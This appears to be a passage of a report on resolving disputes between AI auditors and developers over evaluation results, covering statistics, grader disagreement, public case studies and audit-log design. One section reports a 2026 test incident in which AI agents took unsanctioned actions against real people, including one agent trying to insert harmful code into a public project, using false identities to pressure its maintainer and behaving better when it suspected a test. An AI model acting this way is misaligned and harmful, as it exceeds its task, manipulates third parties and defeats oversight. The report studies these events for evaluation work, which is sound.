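Developers often claim equivalence without doing any of this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had a margin set in advance. In a larger set of published results, Singh found 145 comparisons in which two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of them the models got different questions right. An auditor and a developer who both report 6% should therefore check whether the same prompts failed.

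Singh also calculates how many questions a test needs, but the formula underestimates the number. In one comparison, it gives 2,730 questions for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 2 points. Confirming equivalence requires passing two one-sided tests. If there is no true difference, 2,730 questions give an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both would take about 3,800 questions.

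A wide margin favors the side that hopes to show agreement, so both sides should agree on the margin before the new runs begin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points to show how much the findings depended on the choice. Researchers who derive the margin from their results can rule out differences larger than that margin, but they have not shown equivalence by a standard set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own margins.

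In a dispute about harm, the margin should reflect the consequences. If a chatbot has a million such conversations a month, with a margin of 3 percentage points the parties would treat a difference of 30,000 harmful answers a month as unimportant. A ratio works better for rare behaviour, because rates of 0.1% and 3% would count as equal under a 3-point margin. The parties can record the margin along with the prompts, the number of runs, the grader and the date of the developer's test.

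### Worst prompts and mildest prompts

An auditor who tries many prompts and reports only the worst one will usually overstate that prompt's failure rate. Suppose an auditor runs 50 prompts 10 times each, and each prompt has a true failure rate of 6%. There is a 61% chance that at least one prompt will produce three or more harmful answers. If the auditor publishes that prompt with a failure rate of 30%, a careful developer who reruns it will probably find a rate closer to 6%.

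Reporting a prompt that makes the model fail is still useful, since users may send it too. The auditor should say how many other prompts they tried first, and estimate the failure rate from runs made after choosing the prompt. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts its significance tests for every comparison made, including those the user might prefer not to report.

A developer can create the opposite impression. In the example with two bad prompts, it could rerun the other 18 ten times each and report 180 clean runs. None of those runs would test the two prompts in dispute, but the result would look overwhelming because it would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of occurring if every prompt had a rate of 6%. A developer can also repeat a small test until it comes out clean. At a true rate of 6%, five independent batches of 40 runs have a 36% chance of including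 at least one with no harmful answers.

The two sides can guard against both problems by rerunning the auditor's full list of prompts, or a random sample from it, and publishing every batch.

### Graders that disagree

Two graders can find different rates of harm in the same answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic graders the same 1,040 answers from two open-weight models under attack. The share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model.

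| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

An auditor using HarmBench would have called Llama 2 the more vulnerable model, while a developer using the moderation tool would have said the opposite. The human labels show little difference between the two models. One person produced these labels, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than as ground truth.

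Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, for example. Some came from plain errors, as when the tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The rate also depended on the cutoff. When a model graded the answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, but counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

A grader's mistakes matter most when harm is rare, because there are so many harmless answers to misjudge. If a grader catches a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, an observed rate *q* corresponds to a true rate of

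(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 3%, the auditor's 6% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.4%, and about six of the 12 "harmful" answers would be false alarms.

The software that extracts answers for grading can cause even larger errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that their own program could read only 44% of one model's answers on a truthfulness test and marked the rest wrong. When Singh changed the extraction rule on a mathematics test, the reported accuracy of the same answers rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

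Having the same model grade an answer repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. It is better for the auditor and the developer to exchange transcripts and each grade both sets without knowing which side produced them. If both graders find 12 harmful answers in the auditor's set and none in the developer's, differences in grading do not explain the dispute. People with relevant expertise should read the answers the graders disagree on.

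### Published reproduction thresholds

Few public rules specify how often a finding must recur. OpenAI set one in March 2026 when it launched an AI safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting problems. One category covers attacks in which text planted by a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, for instance to steal data. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI did not give this figure for the other categories, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports a general requirement that issues be consistently reproducible.

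The announcement does not specify how many attempts the 50% refers to. If OpenAI tried each attack 10 times, an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of tests. Even with eight successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would start just below 50%.

The rule helps OpenAI decide which reports to pay for, but it is a poor test of whether a finding is true or important. An attack that works 6% of the time would not qualify, but someone who tried it 50 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

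Anthropic has used a different kind of threshold in a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. A technique counts as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of questions. This threshold measures how widely the technique works, but not how reliably it works on any one question.

Official guidance doesn't set a standard for how many runs are enough. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document, but it excludes the interpretation of results and adversarial testing of safeguards. Auditors and developers therefore have to agree on their own standard, which will depend on the kind of finding.

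| Finding | What confirms it | What rebuts it |
|---|---|---|
| The system did this once | A genuine transcript and a competent judgment that the answer is harmful | Proof that the transcript is false, that it came from another system, or that the answer is harmless. Clean reruns are not enough |
| Harmful answers occur at a rate such as 6% | New runs of the same prompts on the same system, with a result inside a margin agreed beforehand | A counting or grading error, or a clear difference on the same prompts, system and grader. In the example, about 100 clean independent runs would be strong evidence |
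| Harmful answers occur about once in 1,000 runs | Several harmful answers in thousands of runs, each checked by a person, or a validated importance-sampling estimate | About 3,000 clean independent runs if the rate is well established, or about 8,800 if it rests on 3 cases in 3,000 |
| One system is worse than another | A clear difference when both face the same prompts, settings and grader, preferably with a second grader as a check | A difference inside the agreed margin, or a clear reversal, under matching conditions |
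| The harm rate is below a limit | An upper confidence limit below it, such as 0 harmful answers in 300 independent runs for a limit of 1% | A lower confidence limit above it. One harmful answer refutes only the claim that harm never occurs |
| Two results agree, or an update changed nothing | An equivalence test passed at a margin agreed beforehand | An interval for the difference that lies wholly outside the margin |

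## Disputes over language models

In the best-known public disputes over language models, the two sides' results usually differed by too much for chance to explain. The sides had tested different versions of the model or used different set-ups, or one of them had made a mistake.

### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said o3 could solve just over a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which the next-best model solved about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company got this score with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and more of it lets the model reason for longer or try a problem many times.

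OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested the public version and got a score of about 10%, according to a news report republished by BusinessGhana.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so its scores might differ from the preview's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview, said the public o3 was a different model and that every released computing tier was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's but got less attention than the higher one.

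Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch used 290 problems, so 10% is about 29 correct answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap either. If OpenAI used the earlier, 180-problem version of the test and o3 solved 45 problems, those answers alone would give it 15.5% on the later version, assuming that version kept all 180. The remaining explanations are differences in the model and the computing budget, but outsiders could not run the December system to find out how much each contributed.

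Neither side withdrew its figure. OpenAI's 25% was for a version of o3 that customers could not use, while Epoch's 10% was for the version they could use. Epoch had also not disclosed OpenAI's funding until after the o3 announcement. That funding would have been a reason to doubt a result favorable to OpenAI, but Epoch's result was unfavorable.

In a similar case the same month, Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers.

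### Self-reported scores on GPQA

Such gaps may be unusual on simpler tests. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared its results with the developers' published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
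| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The lack of significance is weak support for this, because only gaps of at least about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, would have been significant. The small size of the gaps is better evidence, as the largest was 2.8 points and the published scores averaged only 0.7 points higher.

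The comparison covers one benchmark and only the best model Epoch had tested from each developer. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. A developer could report GPQA scores accurately and still choose a flattering set-up for a test whose results depend more on computing budget.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. When they asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had already complained that GPT-4 was getting worse, and these results seemed to confirm it.

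Days before the paper came out, Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and said each new version was smarter than the last. After publication, OpenAI wrote that most of its measures had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. It also kept the March snapshot available for longer.

The most detailed reply came from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Testing only primes therefore made the March version look nearly perfect at the task and the June version look incapable of it.

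The programming result had a similar flaw. The June version had begun to put its code inside formatting marks that chat windows use to display code neatly. The researchers ran the whole answer, including the marks, so the test failed even when the code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguished a model's capability (what it can do when prompted well) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). The paper had shown a large change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

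Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper. With 500 primes and 500 other numbers, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June result fits the critics' explanation, but a model that almost always answered "prime" could not have reached 84% in March. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step. Once they removed the formatting marks, the June version did better at programming than the March one, by 70% to 52%.

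The dispute moved quickly because OpenAI still let anyone with an account query both snapshots. It ended with a narrower finding that both sides could accept. But a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have seen that software break in June, even if the model had become better at writing code.

### Election answers from an API

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked more than 40 election officials and other experts to rate AI models' answers to voters' questions. The organizers put 26 questions to five models through their APIs. The experts rated about half of the 130 answers inaccurate and about 40% harmful. Meta's Llama 2, for example, wrongly said that Californians could vote by text message.

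Meta called the findings "meaningless". It said that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use a different product, Meta AI. When Meta put the same questions to that product, most of the answers directed users to official sources of election information. Google said it was still improving the accuracy of its API, and Anthropic said it planned to direct users to authoritative voting information.

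The auditors and Meta got different results because they used different set-ups. Meta's objection to testing through an API was reasonable, since voters rarely use one, but other companies build chatbots on such APIs, and the auditors' results were relevant to them. Amazon had made a similar objection when it said that auditors had tested the wrong function of Rekognition.

Meta's reply had weaknesses too. "Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Meta had also judged its product by a different standard, since a referral to an official website is safer than a wrong answer but is not a correct answer. Comparing Llama 2 with Meta AI would have required putting the questions to both and having the same experts judge the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

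The test also had few questions for comparing companies. If experts rated half of a model's 26 answers inaccurate, the 95% interval for its error rate would run from 32% to 68%, even if the questions were independent.

### AI Overviews and doctored screenshots

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for users in the United States. People soon posted screenshots of absurd advice, such as adding glue to pizza sauce. Google replied that many of the searches were uncommon, and that some examples were "doctored" or ones it could not reproduce. OpenAI also objected that the prompts in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit were uncommon.

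Liz Reid, Google's head of search, later acknowledged that some of the strange answers were real and said the company had made more than a dozen improvements. She also said that other widely shared answers, including one about smoking during pregnancy, had never appeared.

Google's failure to reproduce an answer was by itself weak evidence that the answer had never appeared, because the company was changing the system at the time. Its records of past searches could show whether the answer had appeared, but outsiders could not check them. Screenshots shared by users were also weak evidence, since anyone can edit one in a few minutes.

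### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, nobody could reproduce a developer's own results. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, and called it the world's top open-source model. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 79.7% on MATH, a harder mathematics test.

Outsiders could download the weights and test them. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, found that they performed worse than the Llama model Shumer had started from. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, posted new weights and gave some testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got better results through the API but could not verify which model was answering. Some users reported signs that the answers came from Anthropic's Claude.

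In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account of what had happened and files for repeating the tests. Chaudhary had found a bug in the scoring code that had inflated both mathematics results. Without it, the model scored 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Other scores were close to the announced ones. Chaudhary denied that the API had passed requests to Claude.

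The bug explains why two of the announced scores were too high, but not why the first weights did worse than plain Llama. The only available explanation for that is the developers' account of a faulty upload. The private API made outside checking harder because it replaced a file that anyone could examine with a service that only Shumer and Chaudhary could inspect. The section "Checking which model gave an answer" discusses how to test such a service.

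### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an auditor's test caused an incident that both the auditor and the developer then investigated. The auditor, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

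AISI acknowledged that its own choices had contributed. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' safety filters off, and it had no real-time monitoring designed to catch such behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

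Anthropic did not deny that the incident happened. In its first statement, quoted in Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely and said it would investigate. In October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

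The rate of nine in 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

#### Two sets of replays

AISI and Anthropic each replayed the most serious run many times, with simulated tools instead of the real internet. They wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked people who had nothing to do with the test, and whether it would have stopped if it had known more about them.

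*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and removed misleading words such as "persona", which had made real people sound simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue.

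Anthropic began some of its replays before the attack and others in the middle of it or later. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results.

| Who ran the replay | Starting point | Change | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Its earlier reasoning now mentioned possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
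| Anthropic | Middle of the attack or later | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle of the attack or later | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications | Continued in all 25 replays |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications and an explicit instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

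Anthropic's 13% and AISI's 25 out of 25 are compatible because the two intervened at different points. Both told the model, in some form, that it might be harming real people, but Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning before the attack began, whereas AISI added facts to a summary when the attack was already in preparation. In Anthropic's later replays, as in AISI's, telling the model that the targets were real rarely stopped an attack already under way. A direct prohibition usually did, although three failures in 25 give a 95% interval of about 4% to 30% for the failure rate.

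AISI also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. When the summary included about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued when AISI let it resume work. An auditor who only asked the model questions would have missed the problem.

#### Where the two accounts differ

Anthropic and AISI agree on the main events and on the model's tendency to press on, but they describe that tendency differently. Anthropic suggests "momentum", while AISI suspects "motivated reasoning", in which the model accepts poor arguments that let it finish the task. AISI listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One treated an ordinary file for AI coding tools as a sign of a staged target. The two explanations are compatible, and AISI lacks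 the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test its own explanation.

The more important disagreement is about newer models. In Anthropic's early replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased model began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues had also built a new test of 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

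| Model | Attempted delivery | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 |

Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI will not draw that conclusion, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognize that the scenario was a test of their conduct, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Mythos 5 considered that the scenario might be a test in only 2% of runs.

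AISI's caution is justified, and its replays of the July run give further reason for it. Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in those replays, even though it almost never attempted one in the 100 scenarios. A developer could therefore cite real AISI results to show that the problem was nearly gone, while a critic could cite other real AISI results to show that it wasn't.

Some other figures in the table are also hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher with more space. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. It still broke the rules of its task, but its 32% rate may not apply when it believes the situation is real.

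Anthropic also said that the safeguards on Fable 5, a related model it sells to the public, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI ran all its experiments with the safety filters off, so it did not test this claim.

#### How independent the two accounts are

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, but they shared findings while they worked. Both also used Claude models to simulate the tools in the replays and to help classify the results. If Claude tends to misjudge some kinds of conduct, both analyses could contain the same mistake. Their agreement is good evidence, but weaker than agreement between two independent investigations would have been.

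The two organizations agreed that a few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI was also giving METR the transcripts and access it needed for an independent review. An outsider cannot repeat the replays without the transcript and access to Mythos 5 with its filters off.

METR's involvement had already exposed a gap in another Anthropic investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had left out by mistake, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

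### How often each cause appeared

Most of these gaps have a likely explanation, but the evidence for it varies in quality.

| Dispute | Likely cause of the gap | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Different version and computing budget | Statements by OpenAI and ARC Prize, but no outside rerun of the preview |
| GPT-4's changes | Different version, with flaws in the test that exaggerated the effect | Reruns of both snapshots by critics and by the original researchers |
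| Election answers | Different set-up | Meta's description of its own test |
| AI Overviews | Doctored screenshots in some cases | Google's account of its own service |
| Reflection 70B | Error in the developer's scoring code | Published code and weights, although doubts about the private API remain |
| Replays of the UK incident | Different set-up | Published methods from both sides |

The model version contributed to two of the six cases, the test set-up to three, and an error or forgery to three; two cases had two causes. Chance was not the main cause of any case. Outsiders made or spread the errors in two cases, and a developer made them in one.

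Six cases cannot show how often each cause occurs in general. These became well known because the gaps were large or the companies famous, so disagreements due to chance are probably underrepresented. If a developer privately tells an auditor that it got no harmful answers in 40 runs, the auditor may drop a correct finding, leaving no public record of the disagreement.

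## What an audit log has to record

Finding the cause of a disagreement depends largely on what both sides saved during testing. Facchini could not confirm which model had answered in 2025 because the test software had not stored the returned model name. A log is a file in which the software records each request and answer as it happens. Recording an extra field at that point takes almost no effort, but often nobody can recover the missing information later.

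### One answer, field by field

The table shows how the auditor in the painkiller example could record one of the six dangerous answers. It lists each field of a complete entry, with an invented value and the objection that the field helps to answer.

| Field | Example | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | medchat-2026-09-01 | The auditor used an alias, which may have moved |
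| Model returned | medchat-2026-09-01 | The service redirected the request to another model |
| Time sent and received, in UTC | 14 October 2026, 09:31:07 and 09:31:12 | The developer changed the service before or after the test |
| Product, region and account type | API, Germany, paid account | Ordinary users get a different configuration |
| Full input | The auditor's system prompt, earlier messages and question, word for word | The auditor left out the child's weight, or provoked the answer |
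| Settings and seed | Temperature 1, top-p 1, seed 4417, limit of 500 tokens | The auditor chose unusual settings |
| Tools and documents | None | The dose came from a web page, not from the model |
| Raw output | The complete answer and the reason it ended | The auditor quoted selectively, or the answer hit the length limit |
| Request number | req-58d1 | No such request ever reached the service |
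| Grader, version and verdict | Dose checker 1.3: dangerous. Pharmacist: dangerous | The script confused a daily total with a single dose |
| Version of the test code | 9e07c2 | The auditor changed the test between runs |
| Hashes | Codes for the input, the output and the log so far | Someone edited the log afterwards |

Some of these fields are weaker evidence than they seem. The returned model name is only the developer's assertion, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, and an outsider cannot check which model is actually running. The auditor should still save the name, because a developer that later says a different model gave the answer will have to explain why its own service returned this name. (The section "Checking which model gave an answer" covers stronger evidence, including records signed by hardware.) The settings field shows only the settings the auditor requested, and some newer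 models ignore these, so the auditor should also save any warnings and a copy of the developer's documentation from that day.

The log should include requests that failed. Buecheler and colleagues dropped one model, Amazon's Nova Pro, from their shopping study because it so often gave no usable reply. That was reasonable, but another team can review such a decision only if the log contains the unusable replies. In a safety test, an empty reply may mean that a filter worked as intended. If a filter blocks 50 of 200 requests and 6 of the other 150 answers are harmful, the failure rate is 3% with the blocked requests and 4% without them.

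Much of this information is the same for every request, so the software can write it once per run. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for engineering safety analysis that saves a manifest for each run with the code version, model, temperature, seed, hashes of the input files and the exact command that started the run. The tool then adds a line for every call to the model, with the time, number of tokens, delay, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response.

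By default the tool stores only hashes of the texts, which limits how much sensitive data it keeps. That isn't enough for an audit, because a hash can confirm that a saved text is the original, but nobody can recover the text from the hash or use it to grade the answer again.

### Actions and surroundings of an agent

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can explain what it does much later. The log has to record every action in order, the exact reply from each tool, and any summary that replaced the agent's earlier history. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, saves an agent's run as a sequence of events and records the state at the start. It can group the events into nested blocks, so a reader can see which steps belonged to which subtask (*inspect_ai.event*).

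The log also has to record the files and software the agent started with, the accounts it could use, and whether it had internet access. In the institute's July 2026 incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found. Anyone who read only a later agent's actions could easily have thought that agent had come up with the whole plan. An auditor can save a copy of a simulated computer before and after each run but can't save a copy of the internet, so the log should contain every page the agent received.

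Recorded tool replies can be used to replay a run only while the agent repeats its original actions. If the agent sends a new command, the log contains no reply to it. Someone then has to invent one, as the institute and Anthropic did when they had Claude models simulate the tools.

Audit logs provide evidence about both the model and the test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and US government AI institutes, METR and other organizations, recommends using them for both purposes. A model could score zero because it lacked the skill, refused the task or had a broken tool, and a reader can usually tell which from the log.

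### What only the developer can record

The auditor sees the service's inputs and outputs. Only the developer can record which weights, system prompt, machines and number format the service used, how it routed the request, and what each filter decided. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed the routing in its API responses. If the auditor's log shows a refusal, the developer's log can show whether it came from the model or a filter.

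The request number connects the auditor's log to the developer's. The developer can use req-58d1 to look up the dangerous answer and find, say, that it came from a smaller model because the service was busy. If the auditor didn't record the number, engineers have to search by time and question text, which may turn up several similar requests or none.

A developer that reruns the test needs the same fields as the auditor. If both sides have logged a hash of the full input, they can tell when their inputs differ, for example because the developer's engineers left out the child's weight when they copied the question. They still need to compare the texts to find the difference.

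Matching logs from the auditor and the developer are much better evidence than a log from only one of them. An auditor can type a false answer into its own log, and a developer can delete an embarrassing entry from its own, but neither can easily alter the other's copy. However, the developer can say that it kept no record, and the auditor has no way to check.

### Chained hashes

Giving each entry its own hash does not protect a log, because anyone who edits the entry can compute a new hash for it. Chaining makes editing harder. If *r*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the function that computes the hash, the entry gets the code

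*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Each code therefore depends on the entry and on the code before it, and so on all the earlier entries.

Suppose a log contains three doses: 240, 2400 and 200. A toy rule computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the dose and keeping the last three digits, starting from zero. The codes are 240, 080 and 760. If someone changes the dangerous 2400 to 240, the codes become 240, 920 and 640, so the last code changes even though the third dose is the same. It would be easy to find other doses that give the same final code under this rule, but nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code under a real hash function such as SHA-256.

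Someone who controls the whole file can still recompute every code after the edit, so the chain is useful only if somebody else has a copy of one of the codes. The auditor could email the last code and the number of entries to the developer on the evening of the test, which would reveal nothing about the answers. If the auditor later changed entry 57 or removed the last ten entries, the file would no longer match the email. The developer can do the same with its own tests.

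A matching code proves only that the log has not changed since the code was computed. An auditor could have entered a false answer before then. A chain of codes also doesn't reveal runs that nobody logged, a hazard that Tetteh and colleagues identified in AI safety tools generally. The chain would be intact even if an auditor logged only the worst prompt or a developer logged only the clean batch.

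Some outside records can expose runs missing from the log. If the auditor's billing records show 260 requests on the day of the test but the log has only 200 entries, the auditor has to explain the other 60. Both sides can also announce in advance how many runs they will make and with which code. But unlogged runs are harder to detect when a developer tests a model on its own machines or an auditor runs an open-weight model, because neither gets an outside bill.

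### From a published claim back to the evidence

Most readers of a report see its numbers but never the logs behind them. Archie Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, examined whether an outsider could verify developers' claims using only the information released with them. It covered 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Under a six-part scoring scheme, only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to what the developer had used to run it.

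A claim can fail this check and still be true. The 21% figure is also rough, because the study is a small proof of concept and claims from the same document probably share the same gaps. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different scale, and found that 38.1% of 412 claims in model descriptions and evaluation reports were well supported. Among claims about safety, 26.3% were. The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things, but in both studies most claims did not meet the study's standard.

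Outside auditors can have the same problem with old results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure. The researchers could not estimate how much some of the failures they found had changed the score, because nobody could reconstruct the original configuration or because the relevant setting was hidden.

One remedy is a list that links each published number to its source. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, includes one with a file and line for every figure in the text. This makes checking quick, but somebody still has to do it, and according to the paper, people have independently verified only part of the list.

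### Errors in the auditor's own software

A complete log also lets a developer look for the auditor's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested two open-weight models on five safety benchmarks, editing the questions to see whether the scores changed when they should. When they checked their own audit, they found several mistakes, and they sorted the failures in their software into five classes.

| Failure | What happened | What would expose it |
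|---|---|---|
| The edit never reached the model | On two benchmarks the software ignored a change to the answer labels, so every "edited" prompt was identical to the original | Full input |
| The program misread answers | It marked answers wrong when it could not find them in the text | Raw output beside the extracted answer |
| The scoring broke the benchmark's rules | One model scored 99% on a stereotype test because the program counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | Individual scores beside the benchmark's instructions |
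| The error bars ignored pairing | The program treated each original question and its edited version as unrelated | Analysis code |
| The measure did not suit the benchmark | One model's answers never changed when the people in the questions did, which could mean a fair model or a useless test | Nothing in the log. A reader has to know what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure |

The 99% would have looked like excellent fairness in a published table, but it showed the opposite. The team introduced another error while repairing the software. The new version searched the 50 most likely tokens for two answer words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common category. The resulting figures looked plausible, so the researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual results.

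This was one team's software, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of the failures they find, and propose eight details for each:

- an identifier and the class of failure
- when and how someone found it
- which models and tests it affected
- what a reader of the original numbers would have believed
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
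- the fix, with a test that fails on the old code
- how far the main result moved
- whether any of the problem remains

A developer can do more damage with an undisclosed error it finds in the log than with a list of errors the auditor has disclosed, though an auditor may fear that the developer will quote the list to discredit the whole audit.

### Formats, standards and legal duties

Inspect comes closest to the record described here. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, it stores the task, model, settings and token counts, and the input, output, target answer and score for every question. By default, it saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. An auditor who expects a dispute should switch on full recording before the test, because otherwise most entries would lack any detail that appears only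 in the raw response.

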